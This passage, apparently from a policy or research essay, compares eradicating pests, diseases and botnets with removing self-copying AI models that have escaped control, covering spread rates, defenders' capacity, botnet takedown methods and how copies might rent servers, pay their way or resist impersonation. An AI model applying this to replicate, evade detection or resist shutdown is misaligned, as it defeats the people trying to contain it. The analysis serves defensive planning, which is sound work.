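Condition 5 can rule out a campaign that is technically possible. In one of Bomford and O'Brien's examples, an eradication that would pay for itself over 30 years is not worthwhile at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Elimination may also save little money. Removing the foxes from 20,400 hectares of an Australian nature reserve cost $18,000, and keeping others out by regular baiting cost about $16,000 a year. The managers thought this worthwhile because the foxes were killing an endangered bird. Governments would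 presumably also think it worthwhile to remove AI copies that threatened human lives, but they might not pay to find the last copies of a model that did little damage.

When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, though many eradications on islands had succeeded. They concluded that most such pests called for continuing control. Larger eradications have become possible since then. By 2002, according to Veitch and Clout, New Zealanders were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the islands they had cleared 40 years earlier.

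### Small infestations and large ones

In the worked example, each time the population doubles before the campaign begins, the campaign takes only 11 days longer. This is because, in the example, defenders always remove the same share of the copies, however many there are. That is implausible for a large population, since they would have to shut down 20,000 copies on the first day.

Suppose an organisation has only enough staff to remove 1,000 copies a day. A population that doubles every five days adds that many a day once it reaches about 7,200. The defenders can shrink a population smaller than this, but they fall further behind a larger one every day.

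Records from California suggest that weeds present much the same problem. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide*, Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations that the state's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated after staff found no plants for three years in a row.

| Area of infestation (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, still under way |
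|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

The department had eradicated 16 of the 22 infestations that covered a hectare or less, but none of the four that covered more than 1,000 hectares. At Rejmánek and Pitcairn's rate of $96 an hour, each successful eradication in the smallest group cost about $6,000 on average, while each of the largest projects had already cost about $4 million.

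Some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded later, so the table does not give failure rates. It also doesn't prove that large infestations are impossible to remove. The department spent about 16 hours per hectare on the largest group, compared with several hundred on the small ones, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn think that more intensive work might have succeeded.

In the three successful eradications above 100 hectares, the weeds were sparse. Staff had to search the whole area, but in each case they treated less than one hectare of it. A few AI copies scattered across the internet would be a similar problem, with little to remove and a lot to search.

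The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* allows a comparison of early and late responses. It had been spreading in the Mediterranean for about 15 years when, on 12 June 2000, divers found it in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, near San Diego. Genetic analysis showed that it was identical to the Mediterranean plants. *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson, 2005) reports that treatment began 17 days after the discovery. The divers were already surveying eelgrass in the lagoon for a power plant, and the regional water board treated the discovery like an oil spill, which made emergency money available at once. The divers covered the colonies with plastic sheeting and put chlorine underneath. They did the same in Huntington Harbour, where the seaweed turned up a few weeks later.

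Nobody found any more of the seaweed in California after November 2002, according to *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species. The agencies' news release *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006) declared success that July. SCCAT (2021), the coalition that ran the campaign, puts the cost at more than seven million dollars. The seaweed is still present in the Mediterranean.

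The Californian infestations were also easier to search. They were in a lagoon and a small harbour, where divers could cover the whole bottom, while the Mediterranean one spread along open coasts. California benefited from the Mediterranean's experience too, because the federal government had listed the seaweed as a noxious weed in 1999 and officials did not need persuading that it was dangerous. Some scientists nevertheless wanted to study it in the lagoon first, and others doubted that eradication was possible. If the agencies had waited for agreement on either point, they might have lost the chance to eradicate it.

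California eliminated the seaweed locally, but it still grows elsewhere and people can bring in more. Dawson (2024) records new finds of *Caulerpa* in Newport Bay in 2021 and San Diego Bay in 2023 and identifies the aquarium trade as the main source of introductions.

How far a species travels can matter more to eradication than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that breed quickly but do not spread far. Mink breed more slowly but travel much further, and the British campaign against them failed. The ecologist Michael Usher made this comparison in the 1980s, and Bomford and O'Brien cite it. Distance is hardly an obstacle to software, as Palisade's chain of machines in four countries showed.

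### How long the window would be

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest worm of its time and spread too quickly for people to intervene. It began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software that the company had patched months before. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, an earlier worm. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

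Slammer spread fast because it was only 376 bytes long. It fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send it to thousands of addresses a second without waiting for replies. At first, each infected machine infected about seven others a minute. To keep R below 1, defenders would have had to cut off each infected machine within about nine seconds of its infection. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick for people, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

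An AI model cannot spread as fast as Slammer, because its weights are many millions of times larger and it takes time to install. The experiments in the previous section suggest three possible speeds. Palisade's agents needed up to an hour to make a copy. The Toronto worm reached an average of 20.4 machines in a week, or one doubling every 1.6 days. Anthropic's researchers projected that a population on household devices would double every few days, which is roughly in line with the five days in the worked example. The table shows how long each population, starting from one copy, would take to outgrow defenders who can remove 1,000 copies a day.

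| Doubling time | Basis | Size at which the defenders start to lose | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Palisade's copying time, if every attempt succeeded | 60 copies | 6 hours |
| 1.6 days | The Toronto worm's average over a week | 2,300 copies | 18 days |
| 5 days | The worked example | 7,200 copies | 64 days |

Defenders would lose part of this time before they noticed anything. If they took ten days, the median that Palisade cites for companies discovering an intrusion, they would have 54 days left against the slowest population and 8 against the middle one, and would be far too late for the fastest. Hiring enough people to have ten times the capacity would give them only 17 more days against a population that doubles every five days, and a little over three more hours against one that doubles every hour.

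The one-hour doubling time is the least likely to last outside a test. Most attempts by Palisade's open-weight models failed even though the researchers had pointed the models to their targets, and vulnerable servers with suitable chips are scarce. If the internet had 5,000 such servers, a population doubling every hour would fill them in about 12 hours and then stop growing, as Slammer did when it ran out of machines to infect.

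Defenders who had missed the window would then face a large population, but one that was no longer growing. Their progress would depend on how quickly the copies could retake a machine after its owner cleaned it. If the copies depended on a particular flaw, fixing it during the cleanup would keep them from returning, but this would be less effective against a program that looks for a different way in.

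The Toronto figure is harder to interpret. The planted flaws made spreading easier than in many real networks, but the worm had only 33 machines to infect and was running out of targets before the week ended, so its early growth was probably faster than the average.

A population that doubles every five days could keep growing for the longest, although its growth looks slow. Starting from one copy, it would need about 105 days to fill two million cheap devices, roughly the number in the Kimwolf botnet at its peak. This assumes that a small model could spread from such devices at all.

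Copies that paid their own running costs would have a different limit, because each new one would need its own income. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. At those rates, an agent would have about $32 left each week and would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week. The earnings figure comes from one person's report on LinkedIn, and models have become much better at paid work since 2025. An agent could also copy itself faster by stealing, and Qu and colleagues expect that some agents built to earn money would turn to crime if it paid better.

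## What made some diseases eradicable

People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. Other campaigns have failed or are still going on. Success has depended more on whether health workers could find infections, stop them from spreading and be sure that the germ wasn't surviving somewhere else than on how easily the disease spread. Yaws, a skin infection that mostly affects children in the tropics, spreads more slowly than smallpox did, yet it survived a campaign that treated tens of millions of people.

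### The Dahlem criteria

Participants in the 1997 Dahlem Workshop used three criteria to judge whether a disease could be eradicated: an effective intervention, a practical diagnostic test, and a life cycle that cannot continue without humans. Dowdle explains that the intervention and the test have to work in the field as well as in the laboratory. A test must detect any infection that could spread, but it must also be simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories. An intervention that eliminates a disease from a country with good sanitation may fail in a country without it. The participants were less strict about the third criterion, and accepted that a disease that also lives in animals might be eradicable with tools that work against it in those animals.

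They then added economic and political criteria. Eradication costs more than control in the short term and uses money that could go to other diseases. If it succeeds, the disease never harms anyone again and the control measures can stop. A campaign needs political commitment from beginning to end, and people at every level of society have to think the disease is worth eradicating. The strategy must also have worked in a limited area before anyone tries it worldwide.

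A disease can do well on the biological criteria for eradication and still not be eradicated. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* assesses the types of this virus that vaccines cover against the criteria for eradication. Humans are their only natural host and the vaccines work very well, but nobody has yet worked out a global strategy or how to pay for it.

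Experts have also been too optimistic. The International Task Force for Disease Eradication was formed in 1988 at the Carter Center, an American charity. By 1993 it had assessed more than 80 diseases, mainly on scientific feasibility and political support, and judged six eradicable: Guinea worm disease, polio, mumps, rubella, lymphatic filariasis and pork tapeworm. All six still exist. These criteria seem more useful for ruling diseases out than for predicting which campaigns will succeed.

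### Smallpox

Smallpox met the biological criteria unusually well. *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research* lists the main reasons: an effective vaccine that gave lasting immunity, no animal host or insect carrier, and symptoms that made cases easy to identify.

Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed a rash, which was thickest on the face and limbs, and people rarely passed the virus on unless they were visibly ill. Searchers could therefore find cases without a laboratory, by showing villagers a picture of the rash and asking whether they had seen it. Survivors often had scars, so searchers could also tell where the disease had been. Because no animal carried the virus, a region that had eliminated human cases stayed free of smallpox unless a traveller brought it back.

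The smallpox vaccine suited poor, hot countries. Freeze-dried, it lasted about a month at body temperature, so vaccinators didn't need refrigerators in every village. From the late 1960s they used a cheap forked needle that needed only about a quarter as much vaccine and that they could learn to use in minutes. One successful vaccination protected against every strain. The protection weakened with time but lasted for years, long enough to interrupt transmission.

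The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, first resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population, the level needed in theory to stop a disease with an R of 5 from spreading. But the people vaccinators missed tended to live together, and the virus kept circulating among them.

A shortage of vaccine led to a better method of fighting smallpox. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak without enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then sent teams to vaccinate people near each case and in places the virus was likely to reach next. Within months smallpox had disappeared from the region, although fewer than half its people had received the vaccine.

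Foege's method worked because smallpox spread slowly. About two weeks usually passed between one person's illness and the illness of the people they infected. Vaccination in the first few days after exposure could still prevent the disease or make it milder, and a team could vaccinate the people around anyone newly infected before that person fell ill. Mass vaccination has to make over 80 per cent of the whole population immune. Foege's method needs similar coverage only among the people near a case, but it fails if searchers don't hear about the case in time.

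Health workers fighting smallpox put more and more of their effort into searching for cases. In India they went from house to house and offered rewards for reporting cases. WHO certified the eradication of smallpox in 1980, and governments could stop vaccinating against it. The campaign from 1967 onward cost about $300 million, which the world quickly recovered by no longer paying for vaccinations.

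### Rinderpest

Rinderpest killed most of the cattle in herds that had never been exposed to it, and an epidemic in the 1890s caused famine across much of Africa. A vaccine developed in Kenya around 1960 gave lifelong immunity after one dose. Between 1962 and 1976 an international campaign used the vaccine to clear the disease from most of the continent. Governments then cut back vaccination, although the virus was still present in a few remote areas. By the early 1980s the disease had spread across Africa again.

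Those areas had remained infected partly because the vaccine needed constant refrigeration. Around 1990 researchers produced a version that could go without it for about a month. Local herders learned to give the injections and carried the vaccine on foot to places that government vets could not reach, including some war zones. The new vaccine gave no better immunity than the old one, but it could reach the herds in the areas that were still infected. Dowdle emphasises this practical side of an intervention. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the responsible international organisations declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

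Rinderpest was eradicated even though it also infected buffalo and other wild animals, an apparent exception to the Dahlem rule about other hosts. The wild herds could not sustain the virus for long without reinfection from cattle, so it died out in wildlife once vaccination had cleared it from cattle. An additional host is therefore a serious obstacle only if the infection can persist there on its own.

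### Yaws

Yaws causes skin sores and can eventually deform bones. It spreads through skin contact, and a single injection of long-acting penicillin cures it. From 1952 to 1964, WHO and UNICEF helped 46 countries treat about 50 million people, and cases fell by roughly 95 per cent.

The yaws campaign's weak point was diagnosis. Many infected people have no sores, and these hidden infections can outnumber the visible ones several times over. They can become active and contagious again years later. The campaign treated many people who had been in contact with a case, but it couldn't find everyone who was infected. Penicillin also gave no lasting protection, so a cured child could catch yaws again from a playmate who relapsed.

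As visible cases became rare, governments disbanded the special teams and left the remaining cases to ordinary clinics, which had more urgent work. By the late 1970s, yaws was returning in several countries. Eradicating yaws at that stage required several more years of searching more than it required a better drug, but the disease hardly seemed to justify the expense. WHO has tried again since researchers showed in 2012 that a single oral dose of an antibiotic works as well as the injection, and *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* gives its current target as 2030.

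### Guinea worm

The Guinea worm campaign has come much closer to zero cases, without a vaccine or a drug. People catch the parasite by drinking water that contains tiny infected crustaceans. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. If the person puts the leg in a pond to relieve the burning, the worm releases larvae into the water and the cycle starts again. Health workers break the cycle by handing out cloth filters, treating ponds with a chemical that kills the crustaceans, and keeping patients out of the water until the worm is gone.

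An estimated 3.5 million people had Guinea worm disease in 1986. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, reports 14 cases in 2023. The crude methods were enough because they reached people at several points in the worm's life cycle, and because each generation of worms takes about a year.

Guinea worm eradication ran into trouble in Chad. In 2000 the country reported no cases, and its programme switched from actively searching for cases to waiting for reports. Health workers found the disease there again in 2010. In 2012 they discovered that dogs had it too, and laboratory tests could not distinguish the dogs' worms from those in people. *Dracunculiasis Eradication* reports that the number of dogs with known infections rose from 27 that year to 1,011 in 2016. Part of that rise may be due to more people looking.

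Campaigners knew that animals were occasionally infected but had not thought that animals could sustain the disease. They now had to break a second cycle of transmission, in which dogs probably catch the worm from raw fish and frogs as well as water. Dogs can't follow health advice, so the programme asked owners to tie them up in the months of highest risk and to bury fish guts. It also paid rewards for reports of infected animals.

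These measures worked in Chad, where the number of infected animals fell from 496 in 2023 to 146 in 2025. This supports the Dahlem participants' view that a campaign can succeed even when the disease has an animal host. But infected dogs had crossed into Cameroon, which WHO had certified free of the disease in 2007. According to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026), Cameroon had 445 infected animals in 2025, almost two-thirds of all known infections in the world.

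In 2025 there were 10 human cases of Guinea worm worldwide, the lowest total ever, and 684 infected animals, slightly more than the year before. Of the animals, 91 per cent were dogs. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) records one human case from January to April 2026, in Ethiopia, in a patient who had drunk from ponds that baboons also used. Cameroon found 88 infected animals in those four months, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reports that the number in Chad's Moyen-Chari province rose from 26 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, still far below the 873 of 2019.

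In 2023 WHO changed its definition of success to three consecutive years without adult worms in people or animals anywhere. By that standard, the campaign is further from the end than it would seem from the ten human cases alone. Genetic analysis indicates that every country with the disease is failing to detect some infections. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) concludes that the target "still feels some distance away".

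Finding each remaining infection now takes a great deal of searching. Chad's programme received about 400,000 reports of possible infections in 2025 and confirmed 150, or one for every 2,700 reports. *NTD Diagnostics for Disease Elimination* describes this as the usual pattern, in which early gains come fairly easily before costs rise and programmes have to adapt their methods to each place. Meanwhile, CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress* reports that funding for neglected tropical diseases as a whole is about 30 per cent below its level before COVID-19.

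### The criteria applied to AI copies

The table asks of AI copies what the four campaigns had to ask of their diseases.

| Question | Smallpox | AI copies | Does the answer depend on the model's ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a vaccine? | Yes, one for every strain | A patch closes one flaw, which stops a worm that relies on it but not an attacker that finds others | Yes, very much |
| Does protection last? | For years | Until someone finds a new flaw | Yes |
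| Is there a cure? | No | Yes, wiping the machine | Little, once defenders control the machine |
| Is there a test for infection? | Yes, the rash, with laboratory confirmation | Defenders can scan for known weights and the software that runs them, but encryption or retraining could defeat a simple scan | Yes, because a capable copy could disguise its files |
| Is there a visible symptom? | Yes, in nearly every case | Large models use a lot of processing power and move large files; small or idle ones may show little | Partly; size and activity matter too |
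| Is there another host? | No | Possibly machines outside the campaign's reach; stored weights can also restart the population | Partly; small models would have to become able to spread from cheap devices, but stored files exist anyway |

The biggest difference between smallpox and escaped AI copies is the vaccine. A patch protected against Conficker about as well as the vaccine protected against smallpox, and the difficulty was getting people to install it. The Toronto group's worm tried another route when one failed, so patching against it would be more like vaccinating against a virus with a different strain in every village. Defenders could use AI to look for flaws before the worm finds them, but someone would still have to fix each flaw on each machine.

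The Guinea worm campaign has brought cases close to zero without a vaccine by blocking transmission in other ways, such as filtering drinking water. For escaped AI copies, the equivalent would be to limit which machines can connect to one another and what a program can do after it breaks in. Defenders could use these limits without knowing which flaw a copy will exploit. But the limits would also interrupt legitimate work, and a sufficiently capable copy might find flaws in them.

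Rinderpest suggests counting the hosts that can sustain an infection separately from those that can only carry it. The weaker machines in the Toronto experiment, which could not run the worm's model themselves, resemble the wild buffalo: they can carry the infection, but it would not last there once defenders had cleared the machines with GPUs. If a small model could spread from cheap devices without help, those devices would be more like Chad's dogs, able to keep the infection going themselves. Defenders might not discover this until they had cleared the data centres and copies kept coming back.

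The social criteria also look different for escaped AI copies. The Dahlem participants would require evidence that a removal strategy works in a limited area. Nobody has produced it, because the experiments with self-copying models measured how they spread but did not test removing them. An isolated network like the Toronto group's would be a reasonable place to try. Smallpox eradication was a bargain because doctors could then stop vaccinating. Eradicating one model would save little, because computer owners would still have to patch against everything else. The case for paying for the last stages would therefore rest almost entirely on how dangerous people thought the remaining copies were.

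### Patients and machines

The closest precedent for wiping an infected computer is the slaughter of infected cattle, as human medicine has no equivalent. Britain ended a rinderpest epidemic in the 1860s, a century before the modern vaccine, mainly by slaughtering infected herds and restricting animal movement. Wiping a computer costs much less than killing a herd, but a hospital or power company may be unable to spare the machine for even a day.

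Wiping a machine removes the AI copy but does not make the machine immune. If its owner restores it with the same flaw, a copy can take it over again, just as a child treated for yaws could catch the disease again from a playmate.

Software companies can also send a patch to millions of machines in hours, while vaccinators had to visit people one at a time. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Many of those computers needed repair by hand, which took days. A removal tool could travel equally fast, but only to machines that accept updates from its sender, and many cheap or old devices no longer accept any updates.

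Fast copying also helps the attacker. Vaccinators had about two weeks between one set of smallpox cases and the next. Palisade's agents needed at most an hour to make a copy, whereas Anthropic's researchers expect a population on household devices to take several days to double. If defenders could trace a copy's connections and secure the neighbouring machines within a few hours, they would have time to contain the household population as Foege's teams contained smallpox. A population that copied itself every hour would have spread to new machines several times before they arrived.

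## How botnets are cut off from their operators

Police and security companies usually attack the connection between a botnet's machines and its operator, and rarely try to clean the machines one by one. The connection may run through a handful of servers, while the machines are spread across many countries and belong to people who don't know they are infected. A successful takedown can stop most of a botnet's crimes within a day, but it usually leaves the program on the machines. If the program spreads without its operator's help, its reproduction number stays the same.

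### Seizing servers and domains

A bot's program contains the address of the server that sends its orders, either as a number or as a domain name, which the internet's directory system translates into a number. Police can seize the server from the company that hosts it, and the bots then get no answer. But an operator who still owns the domain can point it at a new server within hours, so police also obtain court orders for the domains. The organisation that manages each domain then points it at a sinkhole, a server controlled by the defenders, and the bots connect to that instead.

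In November 2026, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains that supported three kinds of malware, as Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. They dismantled 102 servers behind StealC, a password-stealing program, although investigators had already made seizures against it in June. An operator who has not been arrested can rent more servers, so police may have to repeat the seizures.

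Neither kind of seizure removes the program from the infected machines, and getting their owners to remove it is slow. In May 2018 the FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, which infects routers and similar devices. The Shadowserver Foundation was still sending out daily reports of infected devices in February 2022, according to its *News & Insights*.

### False lists of peers

In a peer-to-peer botnet, which has no central server to seize, each bot keeps a list of the other infected machines it exchanges messages with. Defenders can join such a network by imitating a bot, then get the real bots to replace the addresses on their lists with those of sinkholes, which are machines the defenders control. A bot whose list contains only sinkholes can no longer receive messages from its operator.

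In *P2PWNED* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues examined eleven active peer-to-peer botnets, some with more than a million machines, and tested ways of disrupting them. They found that these networks had no single point of failure, but outsiders could map them and plant false peers. Some, such as Kelihos, were easy to sinkhole, while Zeus and Sality were much more resistant. A Sality bot, for example, preferred peers that had answered it reliably, and it did not readily replace them with new ones.

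Defenders sinkholed the Gameover Zeus network in 2014. It stole banking passwords, and the FBI estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. A bot that lost touch with its peers would generate a list of domains and look for orders there, so the FBI, foreign police forces and several security companies had to plant false peers and take over the domains at the same time. The United States charged the alleged operator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but did not catch him. By the middle of July, about six weeks after the takedown, criminals were distributing a new version that did not use the peer-to-peer network.

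### Sality

Sality survived for another twelve years. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files or opened them from shared folders and USB drives. Its operator later connected the infected machines into two peer-to-peer networks and used them to install other malware. At the botnet's peak, the operator had access to as many as a million machines.

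Europol, the European Union's police agency, had been helping national police forces take down parts of Sality since 2017, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Removing individual parts did not disable the rest. The partners held weekly planning calls in the weeks before the main operation.

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the company's operation against the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026. Sality's bots exchanged messages through "super peers", which were infected machines reachable from the internet. Every bot kept a list of super peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. A super peer gained reputation when it answered and was eventually dropped from the list if it repeatedly failed to. CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that bots discarded the real super peers, then replaced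 them with sinkholes. It began with the lists held by the super peers, because they held the network together. Most of the other machines were behind firewalls or home routers and could not be contacted from outside, so CrowdStrike emptied each one's list when it contacted a sinkhole.

The United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against the domains from which bots downloaded new malware. The operation isolated more than 15,000 machines.

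Sality was vulnerable because its bots accepted any machine that answered in the right format, without checking who ran it. The operator could not easily fix this, because a new version of Sality would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. As a result, the bots were still using a protocol designed some 20 years earlier. Even so, Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who had also worked on the 2013 study, told Reuters that this was the most complex botnet takedown the company had ever carried out (Martin 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

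CrowdStrike considers the network irrecoverable, and that may well be true. But Martin notes that the authorities made no arrests and have not publicly identified the operator, who could try to build another network.

Cleanup of the infected machines is still under way, and the malware remains active on those it has not reached. For the past eight years Sality has mostly installed EggJagger, which detects when someone copies a cryptocurrency wallet address and replaces it with one of the operator's. It presumably needs no further orders to do this, so some victims could still lose money to an operator who can no longer reach their computers. Cutting off the operator also does not stop Sality from infecting files, which never required orders. CrowdStrike says that infections "regenerated continuously" without any effort by the operator.

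### Addresses and machines

Investigators have also linked more than 11 million internet addresses to Sality. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports this as 11 million infected devices, a common mistake. Internet providers often give a customer a new address every few days or weeks, so one infected computer can appear in a sinkhole's records under dozens of addresses. Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected computers, because all the computers in an office may share one address.

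PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, shows how much larger a sinkhole's total count of addresses can be than its daily count. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) of the French security company Sekoia describe a version that spreads on USB drives. Their sinkhole recorded 2.5 million addresses in six months but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day, and they called the network "essentially a small botnet".

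| Botnet | Addresses recorded | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sality | More than 11 million since 2003 | Up to 1 million machines at its peak; just over 15,000 when defenders cut them off |
| PlugX, worldwide | 2.5 million in six months | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day |
| PlugX, United States | At least 45,000 since September 2023 | About 4,258 computers and networks cleaned |

The American address count comes from Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The FBI probably missed some infections, but the count does not mean that it missed nine out of ten. The total number of addresses can make a removal campaign's task look bigger than it is, while a fall in the daily count may only mean that people have switched their computers off.

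The Sality figures also suggest that the botnet, which had been shrinking for years, had lost more than 98 per cent of its machines before the takedown isolated the rest. People replacing old computers or running antivirus software probably caused many of the losses.

### Deleting PlugX

Defenders can sometimes use a botnet's control channel to remove the program. In September 2023, Sekoia took over the one internet address that the USB version of PlugX reported to. Aimé and Meslay warned that the botnet was not completely dead, because anyone else who obtained that address, or could intercept the traffic, could send commands to the infected machines.

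PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. It didn't use public-key cryptography to verify that commands came from its real operator, so it ran commands from whoever controlled the address it contacted. Sality's bots check the operator's digital signature before they run anything new, which presumably explains why CrowdStrike could join Sality's network and break it up but could not use it to distribute a removal tool.

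French police and Sekoia led the PlugX operation. The FBI first tested the deletion command to check that it worked, disrupted nothing else on the computer and did not collect the contents of people's files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the deletions, beginning in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. It did not ask the owners first, but told them through their internet providers.

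The warrants covered only computers in the United States. The same limit applied to an earlier operation against Snake, a Russian spying program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Snake Malware Network* explains that, for victims abroad, the FBI could only notify local authorities and advise them on removal. Other countries had to decide whether to delete PlugX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in deleting the malware, and ten did so. In those ten, the campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses.

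Deletion did not eradicate PlugX either. Sekoia had proposed a more thorough method, which would run a cleaning program on each machine and disinfect any USB drive plugged into it. Most of the campaign used the simple deletion command because it was less intrusive. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that even the thorough method would have missed drives that were not plugged in and computers that never connect to the internet. Somebody who plugs one of those drives into a cleaned computer can infect it again.

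Police have also deleted botnet programs from victims' computers in the operations against Emotet in 2021 and Qakbot in 2023.

### Cleaning Gootloader's websites

In the Gootloader operation of 12 November 2026, the authorities removed malicious code from hacked websites that were spreading the infection. Gootloader's operators had broken into sites built with WordPress, a common publishing program, and used them to offer fake legal documents. Downloading the documents infected visitors' computers, and the operators sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs.

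American authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites, with a court's permission, and seized the American domains that delivered and controlled it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the malware has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. According to Otto, Europol counted 681 cleaned websites, 14 servers and 218 domains. The American and European cleanup totals need not conflict, since one server can host many websites. Neither total includes victims' computers. The authorities again relied on Shadowserver and internet providers to find and warn the owners of those computers.

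Cleaning the websites did, however, prevent new infections, which the Sality operation did not. A hacked site can infect new visitors every day, so cleaning it protects future visitors even if investigators never reach the computers it has already infected. Police did the same on a larger scale against SocGholish, another network of hacked sites, and cleaned nearly 15,000 of them, according to The Record's *Police raid malware network tied to Russia's Evil Corp hacker group*. Site owners still have to change their passwords and install patches, or the operators may hack the sites again.

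### Ending control and removing code

| Method | What it takes away | What remains on infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a server | The place where bots get orders, until the operator sets up another | The whole program |
| Sending a domain's traffic to a sinkhole | The operator's contact with the bots | The whole program, now reporting to defenders |
| Planting false peers | The bots' contact with the operator and with one another | The whole program and any malware it installed earlier |
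| Cleaning hacked websites | A source of new infections | The program, on computers it has already infected |
| Sending a deletion command | The program itself | Whatever weakness let it in |

Only a deletion command removes the program from the victim's computer, and defenders can seldom use one. The program has to accept the command, which usually means that its author was careless or that police have obtained the operator's keys. A court also has to let defenders alter other people's computers. Most takedowns therefore end the operator's control but leave the program in place. This is sensible against ordinary crime, because the operator does most of the harm and a bot that has been cut off does relatively little. It is also why so much old malware can remain in circulation after a series of successful takedowns.

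### What defenders could cut in a population of AI copies

An AI copy that has its own weights and instructions does not need an operator. For example, a sinkhole would have been useless against Palisade's four-machine chain, because none of the copies contacted an operator's server for instructions. The nearest precedent is Sality's file infection, which continued for 23 years whether or not its operator was active.

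Without a control channel, defenders also could not send the copies a deletion command, which worked against PlugX. They might instead leave messages telling copies to shut down, since language models read text written by strangers and have often followed instructions hidden in it. But a copy might not follow the instructions, and defenders would have no good way of knowing how many had shut down.

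Many populations would still depend on other kinds of connection. The most useful one to cut would be a connection to a shared model, like those the Toronto worm's weaker machines and Anthropic's eight emulated devices relied on. Without it, the infected devices could do less than an isolated Sality bot, which can still infect files on its own. If copies instead used a company's model through stolen accounts, the company could close the accounts.

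Copies that rent their own servers, like the agents Qu and colleagues discuss, also need a way to pay. Cutting off payment would do more than a normal takedown, because the hosting company would switch off the server and the copy would stop running. Nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys only the copy holds, but exchanges can refuse to convert the money and hosting companies can refuse the customer, if they can first work out which customers are AI copies. This would not affect copies on hacked machines, which would pay nothing.

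How much communication between copies matters depends on how they run. If a model is split across several television boxes, as in Anthropic's hardware experiment, it stops when the boxes lose contact. Copies that each have a complete model could run without contact. They might still share information about which attacks work or divide up targets, so disrupting their communication would slow them down but not stop them.

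Planting false peers would probably be harder than it was with Sality. Capable copies could demand proof of identity from one another and agree on a new protocol if they noticed strangers in the network. However, defenders who seized a machine could use the keys stored on it to impersonate that copy for a while, and might find others through its messages, so it might be better to watch the channel before closing it. Copies that never communicated would be worse at coordinating, but capturing one would reveal much less about where the others were.

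## Mindless replicators and adaptive operators

Conficker and Emotet both survived the campaigns against them, but for different reasons. Conficker's creators abandoned it, and it survives only because nobody finished cleaning the infected machines. Police removed Emotet, a botnet that spread by email, from its victims' computers, but its operators were still free and released a new version less than ten months after losing the botnet. More thorough cleaning would have eliminated Conficker, but it wouldn't have stopped Emotet's operators from starting again.

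Pests and germs have no operators, but unlike Conficker, they evolve. Animals that survive a poison breed, so later generations may be more resistant to it. An AI copy could behave like any of these, and which one it most resembles affects what a removal campaign would have to do.

### Emotet

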